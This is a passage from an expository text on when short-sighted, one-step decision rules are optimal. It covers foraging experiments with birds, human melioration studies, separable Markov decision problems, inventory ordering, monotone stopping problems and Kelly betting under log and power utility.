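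Stephens and Anderson suggested that the birds used one short-sighted rule in both tasks, choosing whatever gave the most food per second between the choice and the next meal. With an interval of 90 seconds and delays of 5 and 60 seconds, a bird that always takes the smaller meal gets two pellets every 95 seconds, or 1.26 a minute. A bird that always takes the larger one gets four every 150 seconds, or 1.6 a minute. In the two-option task, a bird following the rule compares two pellets in 5 seconds with four in 60, and takes the smaller meal. In the patch-leaving task, it compares two more pellets in 55 seconds with two in 95, because a bird that leaves must wait through the interval before it eats again, so it stays and earns more food in the long run.

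This is not a coincidence of the numbers. Let B₁ be the first delivery in the patch and t₁ the delay before it, B₂ and t₂ the second delivery and its delay, and τ the interval. Stevens and Stephens show that staying gives more food per second in the long run exactly when

B₂ / t₂ > B₁ / (τ + t₁)

and these are the two rates that the short-sighted bird compares.

The one-step deviation test explains why. In a long session without discounting, a choice affects later rewards mainly through the time it leaves, and each second is worth the food that the bird's usual policy earns in it. For a bird that always leaves, that is 2/95 of a pellet. Staying once brings two extra pellets and uses 55 extra seconds, in which the usual policy would earn 55 × 2/95, or about 1.2 pellets, so the bird gains by staying. In the patch-leaving task, the short-sighted comparison is this same calculation. In the two-option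 task, the interval comes before the choice instead of after it, so the short-sighted bird leaves it out and greatly overvalues time.

This is a sound account of when such a rule would work, but it has not held up well as an account of what the birds were doing. In *Choice and context*, Stephens and McLinn (2003) tested the single-rule hypothesis directly with blue jays, and their results did not support it. In one of their tasks, described by Gomes-Ng and colleagues, the birds received the larger meal first and then chose between staying for the smaller one and leaving. The short-sighted comparison at that point was the same as in the two-option task, but the birds went for the larger meal much more often. The birds did, however, treat the interval and the delay in the patch as one combined wait, as Stephens and Anderson had assumed.

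Gomes-Ng and colleagues then ran all three tasks with six pigeons. A helping was four seconds' access to wheat. The larger meal was four helpings, the smaller meal was two, and the interval was 40 seconds. The third column of the table shows the result of the deviation test for their settings, counting only the programmed waits.

| Task | Delay to the smaller meal | Better in the long run | Pigeons mostly chose |
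|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 5 s | Smaller meal | Smaller meal |
| Two options | 30 or 55 s | Larger meal | Smaller meal |
| Two helpings, then stay for two more or leave | 5 s | Leave | Stay |
| Two helpings, then stay for two more or leave | 30 or 55 s | Stay | Stay |
| Four helpings, then stay for two more or leave | 5 s | Stay | Stay |
| Four helpings, then stay for two more or leave | 30 s | Equal | Stay |
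| Four helpings, then stay for two more or leave | 55 or 60 s | Leave | Stay |

The pigeons stayed in every patch condition, whether or not staying was the better choice. Gomes-Ng and colleagues suggest that the birds may have had a habit of returning to whatever had just fed them, and that the light for staying attracted them because it signalled food, unlike the light that followed leaving. Blue jays store food in many places, so they may be more inclined to leave a patch. If so, good performance in a patch task may depend more on a species' habits than on any rule about rates.

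People behave differently again. In *Reassessing intertemporal choice*, Carter, Pedersen and McCullough (2015) had students choose between 25 and 50 cents, using the same delays as for the blue jays. In their second experiment, with 163 students, each extra cent per minute from the larger reward raised the odds of choosing it by about 6% in the two-option task, and by roughly another 5% in the patch-leaving task. The patch version therefore made students more responsive to the rate of pay. But when the two rewards paid equally per minute, the odds of choosing the larger one in the two-option task were about two to one, so these students were not following the short-sighted rule. Carter and colleagues suggest that an option to leave and start again makes it easier to see the choice as one of a series.

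An older explanation of animals' impatience is that delayed food often never arrives, because a rival steals it or a predator interrupts the meal. If that were common enough, γ would be low and taking the quick meal would pass the test. In *The discounting-by-interruptions hypothesis*, Henly, Ostdiek and colleagues (2008) varied how often and for how long they interrupted blue jays, and the birds' choices did not support this explanation. Stevens and Stephens add that interruptions in nature are probably too rare to explain such strong impatience. They also suggest that an animal that ignores the interval may make fewer errors, because short times are easier to tell apart. It is easier to tell 3 seconds from 5, for example, than 11 from 13.

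In some experiments, the trial lasts the same time whichever option the animal takes. Both choices lead to the same state at the same moment, so neither gives up any continuation value and the larger meal is better. *Rationalizing Decision-Making* lists many such experiments in which animals did not always choose the larger meal. An animal that maximised the size of its next meal would have chosen perfectly without any foresight. If these animals were maximising food per second until the next meal, their mistake was to maximise the wrong quantity.

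### People who follow the current return

In *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) studied people who had to discover for themselves how their choices affected later yields. "Melioration" is their word for choosing whatever currently yields more while neglecting that effect. They imagine someone who gets free hamburgers and free caviar, and who enjoys caviar less the more they have recently eaten. To get the most pleasure overall, this person should ration the caviar so that it always tastes better than the hamburger. A meliorator keeps eating caviar until it tastes no better than the hamburger.

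In their equations, a weight μ multiplies the effect of a present choice on later utility. The weight is 1 for someone who maximises and 0 for someone who meliorates. They point out that the value of μ makes no difference when a present choice has no effect on later utility. This is the case in which the immediate-outcome rule passes the test.

Herrnstein and other colleagues published an experiment in 1986 in which 17 people earned two cents each time they pressed one of two keys, and had ten minutes to earn as much as they could. The wait after each press was always two seconds shorter for key 1 than for key 2, but both waits grew with the share of key 1 among the last ten presses. Except for the last few presses, the best policy was to press key 2 every time. Nobody did this, and all but one of the 17 pressed key 1 more often than key 2. Over 40% of them pressed key 1 at least nine times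 in ten. Someone who always pressed key 1 earned 67% of what was possible.

Here the state is the record of the last ten presses. In an illustrative example that reproduces the 67%, someone who always presses key 2 waits 4 seconds each time, and each press of key 1 in the record adds 0.4 seconds to every wait. Pressing key 1 saves 2 seconds now but adds 0.4 seconds to each of the next ten waits, a total of 4. So someone who always presses key 1 would reduce their total wait by pressing key 2 just once. If the machine had added all 4 seconds at the moment of the press, choosing the shorter current wait would also have minimised the total wait.

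With these numbers, impatience would justify key 1 only for a person whose γ was about 0.87 per press or lower, which means discounting by at least about an eighth every five seconds or so. Hardly anyone who consistently discounted that steeply would take part in an experiment that paid at the end.

The 1993 experiments used a "money machine" on a computer screen to test what made people meliorate. Always maximising typically earned about 50% more than always meliorating. In the first experiment, with 64 people, the value of each coin depended on either the last 6 choices or the last 20. On a scale where 1 is perfect maximisation, people averaged 0.81 when 6 choices counted and 0.67 when 20 did. A third experiment, with 44 people, compared varying the coins' value with varying how long they took to drop. In the version most like the 1986 study, the average on a similar scale for melioration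 was 0.31 when value varied and 0.78 when time did.

Both results suggest that people meliorate because they fail to notice or work out the later effects of their choices, which are harder to detect over a long record and when people must judge times instead of reading numbers. Herrnstein and colleagues also consider whether people know they will lose out later but cannot resist the quicker coin. To separate the two explanations, they had 64 people play some rounds in which each coin that dropped was a cent lost. Choosing the quick coin made later ones drop more slowly, so impatience would have helped. People did slightly better in these rounds, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). With a record of ten choices, most still chose what looked best at the moment, now the slow coin, and so lost more money than they had to. Impatience therefore seems to explain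 little of the melioration.

When the record was long, many people split their choices about evenly, which could mean they were choosing almost at random. Failing to maximise is therefore not enough to show that someone is meliorating.

In the last experiment, Herrnstein and colleagues gave hints to some of the 36 participants. In the final third of the session, people given no hint chose the quicker but worse option 86% of the time. The figure was 73% for people told that repeated choices might change the speed of payment. It was 40% for those told which option sped up payment on both options and which slowed it down, but only three of the twelve people in that group came close to maximising. Some who ignored the hint said they didn't believe it, or that their own results had made them doubt it.

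Practice did not correct the mistake either. In the group with the weaker hint, the share of worse choices rose from 58% in the first two thirds of the session to 73% in the last third. Each time these people compared the two options, the quick one was quicker, so their experience seemed to confirm the rule. To discover that choosing the slow option shortened later waits for both options, they would have had to choose it several times in a row.

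## Problem structures in which the one-step rule is exact

The one-step deviation test can take a lot of work in a large problem, but it is unnecessary in two kinds of problem whose structure guarantees that a comparison one step ahead finds the best long-run policy. In a separable problem, each choice determines its own share of total utility and does not affect the other shares. In a monotone stopping problem, once stopping is better than taking exactly one more step, this remains true whatever happens next. In both, the quantity to compare is usually something other than the raw reward.

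### Separable problems

Sobel (1981), in *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, gives three conditions under which the solution to a one-period problem is also optimal in the long run:

1. Each reward is the sum of a part that depends on the current state and a part that depends on the current action.
2. The probabilities of the next state depend on the action, but not on the state in which the agent takes it.
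3. The best action in the one-period problem is "ad infinitum repeatable", so an agent that takes it once can keep taking it for ever.

To see why these are enough, write the reward as K(a) + L(s), where K is the action part and L is the state part. The agent starts in state s₀, takes action a₀, moves to s₁, and so on. Its total utility is

L(s₀) + K(a₀) + γ[L(s₁) + K(a₁)] + γ²[L(s₂) + K(a₂)] + …

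The action a₀ helps to determine s₁, but L(s₁) appears in the same bracket as a₁. Moving each state part back to the action that produced the state gives the same total in a different order:

L(s₀) + [K(a₀) + γL(s₁)] + γ[K(a₁) + γL(s₂)] + …

Nothing the agent does can change L(s₀). Because the next state depends only on the action, the expected value of each bracket depends on one action alone:

G(a) = K(a) + γ · E[L(s′)]

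No bracket can exceed the highest value of G. If the agent can take the action with that value at every step, every bracket reaches this maximum, so no other policy can do better.

G differs from the immediate reward because it includes the reward that the next state will bring. All the options in a given state share the same L(s), so an agent that maximises immediate reward picks the action with the highest K(a). An agent that maximises G must also consider the next state, but no states after it, because continuation values here differ only by the difference in L.

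The farmer's field nearly has this structure. Its state next season depends only on whether the farmer crops or tends, as the second condition requires. But cropping brings 4 more than tending in a good field and only 2 more in a poor one, so the reward does not split into two parts. Suppose instead that tending a poor field gives a reward of −2. Cropping then brings 4 more than tending in either state, and a good field brings 8 more than a poor one whatever the farmer does. We can set K at 0 for cropping and −4 for tending, and L at 10 for a good field and 2 for a poor one. Then G is 2γ for cropping and 10γ − 4 for tending, so the farmer should always tend if γ is above 0.5 and always crop if it is below. At γ = 0.9, G is 1.8 for cropping and 5 for tending, but a farmer who compared raw rewards would crop every season.

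The same reasoning works for an agent that maximises its average reward per step without discounting. Kantawala (2025), in *Epsilon-Optimal Policies for Average-Cost Separable MDPs with Perturbations*, separates the equation for the best average reward into a term that depends only on the current state and a term that does not depend on it. The agent's choice affects only the second term, so the same action is best in every state.

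*Separable Markovian decision problems* (1967) uses car replacement as an example. When a driver trades in one car for another, the trade-in value depends on the old car, while the price and running costs depend on the new one. The age of the driver's car next year depends only on which car they buy. But keeping the old car may not fit this structure. If dealers charge more for a car than they pay for it, a driver who keeps their car saves the dealer's margin, and that saving depends on the old car and the choice together.

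### How much stock to order

Suppose a shop orders stock at the start of each period at 10 a unit. Each unit left over at the end of the period costs 1 to hold. If the shop runs out, customers wait for later deliveries, and each unit owed to them costs the shop 9 per period. Demand has the same probability distribution in every period, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

The shop's ordering problem is separable if we define the action as the stock level *y* that the shop reaches after ordering. If the action were the number of units ordered, next period's stock would also depend on current stock. Suppose the shop starts with *x* units, where a negative *x* means that customers are waiting. The order then costs 10(y − x), which splits into 10y and −10x. Holding costs, shortage costs and next period's stock depend only on *y* and demand. The state part of the reward is therefore 10x, because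 each unit already in stock is one that the shop doesn't have to buy.

To find the best level, consider raising *y* by one unit:

- The unit costs 10 now and saves a purchase of 10 next period, worth 9 today. The net cost is 1.
- If demand turns out to be lower than *y*, the shop also pays 1 to hold the extra unit.
- If demand turns out to be higher, the extra unit saves a shortage cost of 9.

If *p* is the probability that demand is below *y*, the extra unit is worth buying as long as 9(1 − *p*) is more than 1 + *p*, which is true until *p* reaches 0.8. The shop should therefore order up to the 80th percentile of demand.

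Chen, Isik and Milz (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Dynamic Programming in Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control*, give the general formula. With unit cost *c*, holding cost *h* and shortage cost *b*, the target percentile is

(b − (1 − γ)c) / (b + h)

which is 8/10 here. (They assume that the shortage cost is higher than the unit cost, which isn't true in this example. The calculation only needs the shortage cost to be higher than (1 − γ)c, the amount the shop saves by putting off a purchase for one period, which is 1.)

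By contrast, a shop that gives no credit for leftover stock orders nothing, even for customers who are already waiting, because each extra unit costs 10 and can save at most 9 this period. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 and the shop starts empty, its expected cost in the first period is 450, compared with 850 for a shop that orders up to 80. But its backlog then grows by an average of 50 units a period, so its total discounted cost is 45,000, compared with 5,800 for the best policy.

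The size of the credit matters much less than having one. If the shop forgets to discount and credits leftover stock at 10 instead of 9, it orders up to the 90th percentile, and its total cost rises only to 5,850.

The word "myopic" is misleading in inventory research. *The Finite Horizon Nonstationary Stochastic Inventory Problem* describes a myopic policy as one that sets orders as if leftover stock could be sold for its full purchase price. A theorem that such a policy is optimal does not justify considering only this period's cash.

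### When the best action cannot be repeated

The credit of 9 is right only if the shop would otherwise buy the unit next period. In the example it always would, because demand is never negative. A shop that orders up to 80 therefore never starts the next period with more than 80, and can always order up to 80 again.

Now suppose an umbrella shop has the same costs, but demand runs from 0 to 100 in rainy months and from 0 to 20 in dry ones. The one-period targets are 80 and 16. If the shop orders up to 80 in the last rainy month, it has a 64% chance of starting the first dry month with more than 16 umbrellas. In that case it would order none, so an extra leftover umbrella would save no purchase that month. A credit of 9 is therefore too high, and the shop should order up to a level below 80 in the last rainy month.

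*Inventory Control with Modulated Demand and a Partially Observed Modulation Process* (2018) deals with this kind of changing demand. Assuming that a shop can always reach its one-period target makes its expected costs easy to calculate, but gives only a lower bound on the true costs, because a shop with too much stock cannot reduce it by ordering. Growing demand is easier to handle because stock left over from one period is less likely to exceed the next period's target. *The Finite Horizon Nonstationary Stochastic Inventory Problem* notes that earlier research had shown myopic policies to be optimal when demand increases over time.

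A shop may start with more stock than its target. In the model that Chen and colleagues use, the one-period rule is still optimal. The shop waits until its stock falls below the target and then orders up to it. Small changes to the costs can make the starting stock matter. *Optimal myopic policy for a stochastic inventory problem* adds a fixed penalty each time the shop runs out. Ordering up to the one-period target is then always optimal if the shop starts below it, but if the shop starts above it, the result needs extra assumptions about costs or demand. A shop that sells several products can have too much of one and too little of another. Ignall and Veinott (1969), in *Optimality of Myopic Inventory Policies for Several Substitute Products*, found conditions under which minimising the current period's expected cost is optimal whatever the starting stocks.

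*A Note on "Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games"* (Köchel, 1985) gives a counterexample showing that Sobel's original conditions were slightly too weak, and offers several ways to strengthen or change them so that the one-step policy is optimal from every starting state.

The one-step rule can fail when the best action is not available in the starting state. Suppose an untrained worker can choose each year between a job that pays 5 and a training course with a grant of 4. After the course, the worker can do a job that pays 10 every year. Pay depends only on the action, and so does whether the worker is trained afterwards. The job that pays 10 has the highest one-period score, and anyone who has it can keep it for ever. But the untrained worker cannot take it, and the job that pays 5 scores higher than the course. With γ = 0.9, doing that job for ever is worth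 50, while taking the course is worth 4 + 0.9 × 100 = 94. The one-period score includes the reward from the next state, but not the value of the options available there. Anyone using Sobel's result should therefore check that the best action is available from the start, as well as repeatable once taken.

### Other problems that reduce to a single period

Later work has found more problems that an agent can solve one period at a time. One class studied by Sobel and Wei (2010) in *Myopic Solutions of Homogeneous Sequential Decision Processes* has a reward that is homogeneous in the state, so multiplying the state by a factor multiplies the reward by a fixed power of that factor. For example, doubling a firm's capital might double the firm's earnings from each way of using that capital. They apply their results to investment and to revenue management, where a firm decides how to price or ration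 limited capacity. *Myopic Solutions of Affine Dynamic Models* gives further conditions and applies them to fish farming and to competing firms that advertise.

Financial rules can also remove the reason to hold back now in order to gain later. Fan, Lin and Xu (2026), in *Voluntary Renewable Programs*, study an electricity company that sells renewable power at a premium. It must spend the revenue on building or supporting renewable capacity, and it cannot borrow or save between years. They prove that, under certain conditions, a company that adds as much capacity as it can each year ends up with the most capacity in the long run. If the company could save, it might do better by waiting for construction costs to fall.

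### Selling a house when offers stay open

In a stopping problem, the agent decides at each step whether to stop and collect a payoff or continue. Suppose a house seller gets one offer a week, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and pays 2 in advertising for each offer. Past offers stay open, so a seller who stops gets the best offer so far minus the total advertising costs.

The one-step rule for stopping problems compares stopping now with taking exactly one more step and then stopping. If the best offer so far is M, the next offer beats it with probability (100 − M)/100, and by (100 − M)/2 on average when it does. The expected gain from one more offer is therefore (100 − M)²/200. At M = 60 this is 8, more than the cost of 2, so the owner waits for another offer. At M = 80 it is exactly 2, so the owner stops as soon as someone offers 80 or more.

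This comparison includes more than the immediate reward. Waiting for another offer has an immediate reward of −2, so an owner who considered only the immediate reward would always sell to the first bidder, for an average of 48 after costs.

Stopping at 80 is the best possible policy. The best offer so far never falls, so once it reaches 80, no later offer can be worth waiting for. Thomas Ferguson's chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* traces the general idea to a 1961 paper by Chow and Robbins. A stopping problem is monotone if, once the one-step comparison favours stopping, it will favour stopping at every later step, whatever happens in between. In symbols, let Yₙ be the payoff from stopping after *n* steps. The comparison favours stopping when

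Yₙ ≥ E[Yₙ₊₁]

where the expectation uses everything the agent knows after *n* steps. The problem is monotone if this inequality, once true, stays true with probability 1.

In a monotone problem with a fixed last step, the one-step rule is optimal. Half of the proof applies to every stopping problem: if taking one more step and then stopping beats stopping now, the agent should go on. So in any stopping problem, the rule can only go wrong by making the agent stop too early.

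For the other half, suppose that three steps remain and the comparison favours stopping. Because the problem is monotone, the comparison would also favour stopping at each later point. With one step remaining, stopping is therefore at least as good as taking it. With two remaining, an agent that took one more step should stop straight afterwards, so going on amounts to taking exactly one more step, which the comparison has already shown to be no better than stopping. The same argument covers three steps, or any number.

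If the agent can continue forever, the result needs an extra condition. Ferguson imagines payoffs of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on for stopping, and a payoff of 2 for never stopping. The one-step comparison always favours stopping, so an agent that follows it takes the 1 and misses the 2. It suffices that the best expected payoff with a deadline approaches the best expected payoff without one as the deadline moves later. The house sale meets this condition.

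Christensen and Irle (2017) point out in *The Monotone Case Approach for the Solution of Certain Multidimensional Optimal Stopping Problems* that the one-step rule in a monotone problem is optimal for every time horizon. The owner who can keep offers open should stop at 80 whether ten or a thousand more offers could arrive.

In another of Ferguson's examples, a burglar has a 0.9 chance of getting away with each burglary, takes 100 on average, and loses everything if caught. A burglar who has S can expect to have 0.9(S + 100) after one more burglary, so he should retire on reaching 900. The problem is monotone because his total never falls while he is free. If some burglaries could lose money, the total might drop back below 900, and the one-step rule would no longer be guaranteed to be optimal.

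A publisher deciding how many times to proofread a book can have a monotone problem for a different reason. Suppose the book has about 100 misprints, each reading finds half of those that remain, and a reading costs as much as leaving five misprints in print. Successive readings find an average of 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 and 3.1 misprints. The publisher should stop after four, because the fifth would cost more than it saves and later ones would find even fewer. (In Ferguson's version, the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution, so what one reading finds does not change the forecast for the next.)

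### When offers lapse

Now suppose that each offer lapses unless the owner accepts it at once. Waiting for one more offer and accepting it is worth 50 − 2 = 48 on average, so an owner who follows the one-step rule accepts any offer of 48 or more. The average accepted offer is 74. The owner needs about 1.9 offers on average to get one that high, at a cost of 3.8, and so earns about 70.

An owner who holds out for 80 does much better. The accepted offer then averages 90, and getting it takes five offers on average, at a total cost of 10, which leaves 80. Another of Ferguson's chapters, *Applications*, shows that this threshold is the best possible. For offers spread evenly between 0 and 1 at a cost of *c* each, the best threshold is 1 − √(2c) if *c* is at most 1/2, so c = 0.02 gives 0.8.

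The best threshold is the same whether offers expire or stay open. An owner who holds out for 80 never goes back to an earlier offer, because they would have accepted any offer of 80 or more when it arrived. The right to go back therefore has no value to an owner who follows the best policy.

The one-step rule fails because the problem is no longer monotone. Under the rule, an owner offered 60 should stop, because 60 is more than 48. If they refuse and the next offer is 20, they should go on. The figure of 48 assumes that the owner must accept the next offer however low it is, but they could refuse that one too. The comparison also leaves out this option when offers stay open, but there it doesn't matter, because an owner who already has 80 would never use it.

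The one-step deviation test from the previous section reveals the mistake. An owner who refuses 60 once and then goes back to accepting anything above 48 expects to earn about 70. Unlike the one-step comparison, the test takes into account that the owner will turn down bad offers later.

A threshold of 48 would be best if exactly one more offer could arrive. The best threshold is about 60 with two more offers and about 66 with three, and it rises towards 80 as the number of possible offers grows.

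### Changing what counts as a step

Some problems become monotone when we count their steps differently. Suppose an employer interviews ten candidates in random order, must accept or reject each one on the spot, and wants only the best. After *t* interviews, a candidate who is the best so far is the best of all with probability t/10. The next candidate is the best of all with probability 1/10. If each interview is a step, the one-step rule compares these two probabilities, and the first is never lower. The first candidate is always the best so far, so an employer who accepts when the probabilities are equal hires the first candidate and gets the best one only 10% of the time.

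Ferguson credits Dynkin with a simple change that makes the problem monotone. A step now runs from one best-so-far candidate to the next, skipping everyone in between. If the third candidate is the best so far, hiring that person succeeds with probability 0.3, while waiting for the next best-so-far candidate and hiring them succeeds with probability 0.399. For the fourth candidate, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.398. The employer should therefore reject the first three candidates and hire the next one who is better than all before. This policy is optimal and succeeds about 40% of the time.

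*A General Method for Finding the Optimal Threshold in Discrete Time* (2017) applies a similar idea to a wider class of problems by considering them only at selected moments. According to the paper, monotone problems are among the few stopping problems that are easy to solve, but most non-trivial problems in the wider class are not monotone in their original form.

### Rising costs and repeated stops

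An AI agent that can keep consulting tools before it acts needs a rule for when to stop. In *Cognitive Friction*, Di Gioia (2026) tested an agent that stops when the expected information from its best available query no longer justifies a penalty that rises with elapsed time and network load. In a simulated medical diagnosis task under heavy time pressure, Di Gioia also gave some weight to the value of continuing after the next query, and found that this value was zero throughout.

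Rising costs help make such a problem monotone, because a query that is too expensive now will be even more expensive later. But they don't guarantee it, since the answer to one query can make another informative enough to justify its higher cost. The result in the diagnosis task therefore doesn't show that one-step stopping will work for agents whose queries build on one another.

When an agent can stop more than once, the one-step rule needs a stronger condition to be optimal. Ano (2026) proves in *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* that the rule is optimal if the problem is monotone for each number of stops remaining, and gives a counterexample showing that being monotone for a single stop is not enough.

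Suppose someone has tickets to sell and can sell at most one a day, from Monday to Thursday. The price on Monday is 10. After that, it is equally likely to be 14 on Tuesday and 0 from then on, or 10 on Tuesday and 25 on both Wednesday and Thursday. With one ticket, the problem is monotone. The seller waits on Monday, because the average price on Tuesday is 12, then sells on Tuesday for 14 or on Wednesday for 25.

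With two tickets, selling one on Monday and the other at the best later time brings an average of 10 + 19.5 = 29.5. Making the first sale on Tuesday, whatever the price, brings either 14 + 0 or 10 + 25, an average of 24.5, so the one-step comparison favours selling on Monday. But a seller who waits on Monday can also wait on Tuesday if the price is 10, and then sell both tickets for 25 each. This plan brings either 14 or 50, an average of 32. The one-step comparison leaves out this plan because it considers waiting only one day, which looks like a loss, and the plan can require waiting two.

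Ano also shows that this cannot happen if the expected gain or loss from waiting one more step is known in advance for every step. A problem that meets this condition and is monotone for one stop is monotone for any number of stops. The ticket seller's problem doesn't meet the condition, because the expected gain from waiting on Tuesday depends on which prices turn up.

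## Repeated investment and gambling

An investor's gains and losses multiply from one round to the next, whereas a shop's costs add up. An investor who starts with 100 and gains 50% has 150 at risk in the next round, and a 40% loss then leaves 90. Suppose the investor cares only about final wealth, leaves every gain invested, and can choose in each round what share of current wealth to risk. Whether a one-round rule is exact then depends mainly on the shape of the investor's utility function.

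### Log utility

If wealth starts at W₀ and each round *k* multiplies it by Rₖ, final wealth is

Wₙ = W₀ × R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

log Wₙ = log W₀ + log R₁ + log R₂ + … + log Rₙ

The share of wealth risked in a round affects only that round's term in the sum that gives log final wealth. An investor whose utility is the logarithm of final wealth can therefore maximise expected log wealth at the end of the current round, however many rounds remain. In the one-step deviation test, the continuation value is always log wealth plus an amount that doesn't depend on the stake.

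Take a bet at even odds that a gambler wins with probability 0.6. Staking a share *f* of wealth multiplies wealth by 1 + f after a win and 1 − f after a loss, so the gambler maximises

0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f)

This is highest when 0.6/(1 + f) equals 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2, so the gambler stakes 20% of current wealth every time. Six wins and four losses then multiply wealth by 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴ ≈ 1.22, which is growth of about 2% a round. For any even-odds bet with a probability *p* of winning above one half, the best share to stake is 2p − 1. The formula comes from Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), and gamblers call this stake the Kelly bet.

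Ferguson, in *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, proves that a gambler with log utility has no reason to hold money back today, even if a much better bet is coming tomorrow. Maximising expected log wealth in each round remains exactly optimal when the chance of winning changes from round to round, and even when earlier results affect later chances. In one of his examples, a gambler bets on the colour of each card turned over from a shuffled pack. If three red cards and one black card remain, red has a probability of 3/4, so the gambler stakes half of their wealth on red without needing to consider later cards.

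The proof assumes that the gambler's stake has no effect on later chances, so it doesn't cover someone whose bets are large enough that bookmakers start offering worse odds.

### Power utility and Mossin's result

A power utility function has the form Wᵃ/a, where *a* is any number except 0. With a = 1 utility is linear in wealth, with a = ½ it is proportional to the square root of wealth, and with a = −1 it is −1/W, which makes a gambler more cautious than log utility does. Raising a product to a power gives another product:

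Wₙᵃ = W₀ᵃ × R₁ᵃ × R₂ᵃ × … × Rₙᵃ

If the rounds are independent, the expected value of this product is the product of the expected values. The gambler can then treat each round separately, maximising the expected value of Rᵃ if *a* is positive and minimising it if *a* is negative.

The table shows the best stakes for the bet won with probability 0.6, and the wealth they lead to after ten rounds, starting with a wealth of 1.

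| Utility | Share staked each round | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/W | 10.1% | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| log W | 20% | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| √W | 38.5% | 1.01 | 2.10 |
| W | 100% | 0 | 6.19 |

The gambler with linear utility stakes everything every time. This gives the highest mean, 6.19, but the gambler has a 0.6% chance of ending with 1,024 and a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing.

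All four gamblers follow a one-round rule that is exact for their own utility, so a rule's exactness is no evidence that the utility function is sensible. Most people would refuse to swap everything they own for a 0.6% chance of a fortune. For them, the problem with the last row is the linear utility rather than the one-round rule, because looking further ahead would lead to the same stakes.

In 1968, the economist Jan Mossin studied investors who choose as though the next period were the last. He called such a policy myopic, according to *Jan Mossin*, a page from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH). He showed that a myopic policy is optimal if returns in different periods are independent and the investor has constant relative risk aversion, meaning they would risk the same share of their wealth on a given bet whether rich or poor. Log and power utilities have this property.

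Baucells and Sarin (2019), in *The Myopic Property in Decision Models*, generalise the result to investors who may like risk. They consider investments with constant returns to scale, where doubling the stake doubles the gain or loss. With independent returns, only log and power utilities make the one-period rule optimal, and the power utilities include the linear one and convex ones such as W². With serially correlated returns, where one period's result changes the odds in the next, only log utility does. (Another utility function may happen to work for a particular set of returns, but an investor can't rely on it in general.)

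Mossin's result implies that investors should not become more cautious as they approach retirement, because the best share of wealth to risk doesn't depend on how many rounds remain. *The Mossin-Samuelson Model*, a chapter of an investment textbook, describes this conclusion as clear but counterintuitive.

The usual advice makes more sense once people have a salary as well as savings. Suppose someone with log utility and savings of 100 gets one chance at the bet with probability 0.6, and will receive a salary of 100 afterwards. Their final wealth will include the salary, so the best stake is 20% of 200, which is 40% of their savings. The one-round rule applied to savings alone gives a stake of only 20. A year later, when the salary has been paid and no more is due, they should stake only 20% of what they have. So someone with log utility can risk a smaller share of their savings as they age,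 because they have less salary still to come. The product formula fails in this case because money enters from outside, and it also fails if the investor spends some of the money along the way.

### When one round changes the odds of the next

To see why correlated returns rule out power utility, suppose the first bet still has a winning probability of 0.6. The second bet has a winning probability of 0.9 if the gambler wins the first. If the gambler loses the first, the second bet is fair, so a risk-averse gambler would not take it.

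The gambler with log utility stakes 20% on the first bet, as before. The one with square-root utility should now stake 57% instead of 38.5%, and the one with utility −1/W should stake 4.6% instead of 10.1%. Under square-root utility, money is most valuable just before a very good bet, so the gambler should take more risk to have more money when that bet comes. Under −1/W, money is most valuable when no good bet is coming, so the gambler protects against losing the first bet. With log utility, a good second bet adds the same expected utility however much wealth the gambler has, so the first stake stays the same.

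In an example from Ferguson, a gambler with linear utility can bet twice at even odds on the same kind of event, and treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The first bet then has a winning probability of one half, so staking everything and staking nothing give the same expected wealth after one round. A win would raise the estimated probability for the second bet to 2/3, and a loss would lower it to 1/3. Over both rounds, staking everything on the first bet gives an expected final wealth of 4/3 of the starting amount, compared with 7/6 for staking nothing on it. The gambler sees the first result in either case, so the advantage comes entirely from having more money when the second bet is favourable. Ferguson adds that such a gambler may even have to stake everything on a bet with unfavourable odds.

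With log utility, the gambler in this example stakes nothing on the first bet, then a third of their wealth on the second if the first would have won. The gambler does not need to know the probability of winning, because they can average over its possible values and use that average.

Some people would pay to avoid bets whose probabilities they don't know, an attitude economists call ambiguity aversion. Baucells and Sarin represent it with the recursive smooth model, in which a person works out the expected utility under each probability that might be correct, then applies a second curve, the ambiguity curve, that can penalise differences between the results. They show that when returns are serially correlated, no one-period rule is optimal for an ambiguity-averse person, even with log utility. When returns are uncorrelated, a one-period rule can still be optimal, but only for certain pairs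 of utility and ambiguity curves, which they identify exactly.

### Two dollars and a target of six

Even with independent bets, maximising the immediate outcome can fail to maximise long-run expected utility if the gambler's utility has another shape. Suppose a gambler has $2 and can play a game up to four times. Each time, she stakes a whole number of dollars, which she doubles with probability 0.4 and loses with probability 0.6. She only cares about finishing with at least $6, the price of her ticket home.

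A one-step rule would maximise her chance of having $6 after the next play. She can't have more than $4 by then, so that chance is zero whatever she stakes, and the rule doesn't help her choose. If she maximises expected wealth instead, she never plays, because each dollar staked returns only 80 cents on average. She also stakes nothing if she maximises expected log wealth. All of these rules can leave her with no chance of getting home.

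If she plans ahead, her best chance is 19.84%, which she can get by staking $2 at every play until she has $6 or nothing. She succeeds if she wins the first two plays (probability 0.16) or if she wins, loses and then wins twice more (probability 0.0384).

Even when she can reach the target in one play, looking only one play ahead can mislead her. With $4 and three plays left, she has a 40% chance of reaching $6 on the next play whether she stakes $2, $3 or $4. But if she stakes $2 and loses, she still has $2 and two more plays, which raises her overall chance to 49.6%. If she loses a stake of $3 or $4, she can no longer reach $6 in the plays that remain.

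### Is long-run growth a reason to adopt log utility?

Mathematicians and economists have argued since the 1950s over whether people who bet or invest repeatedly ought to have log utility, whatever their attitude to risk. Kelly, who worked at Bell Labs, was looking for a practical meaning for the rate at which a noisy communication line carries information. He imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over such a line before the bookmakers do. If each message is correct with probability 0.6, the gambler's capital can grow by at most about 2% a bet, and this maximum rate, measured in the right units, equals the information rate of the line.

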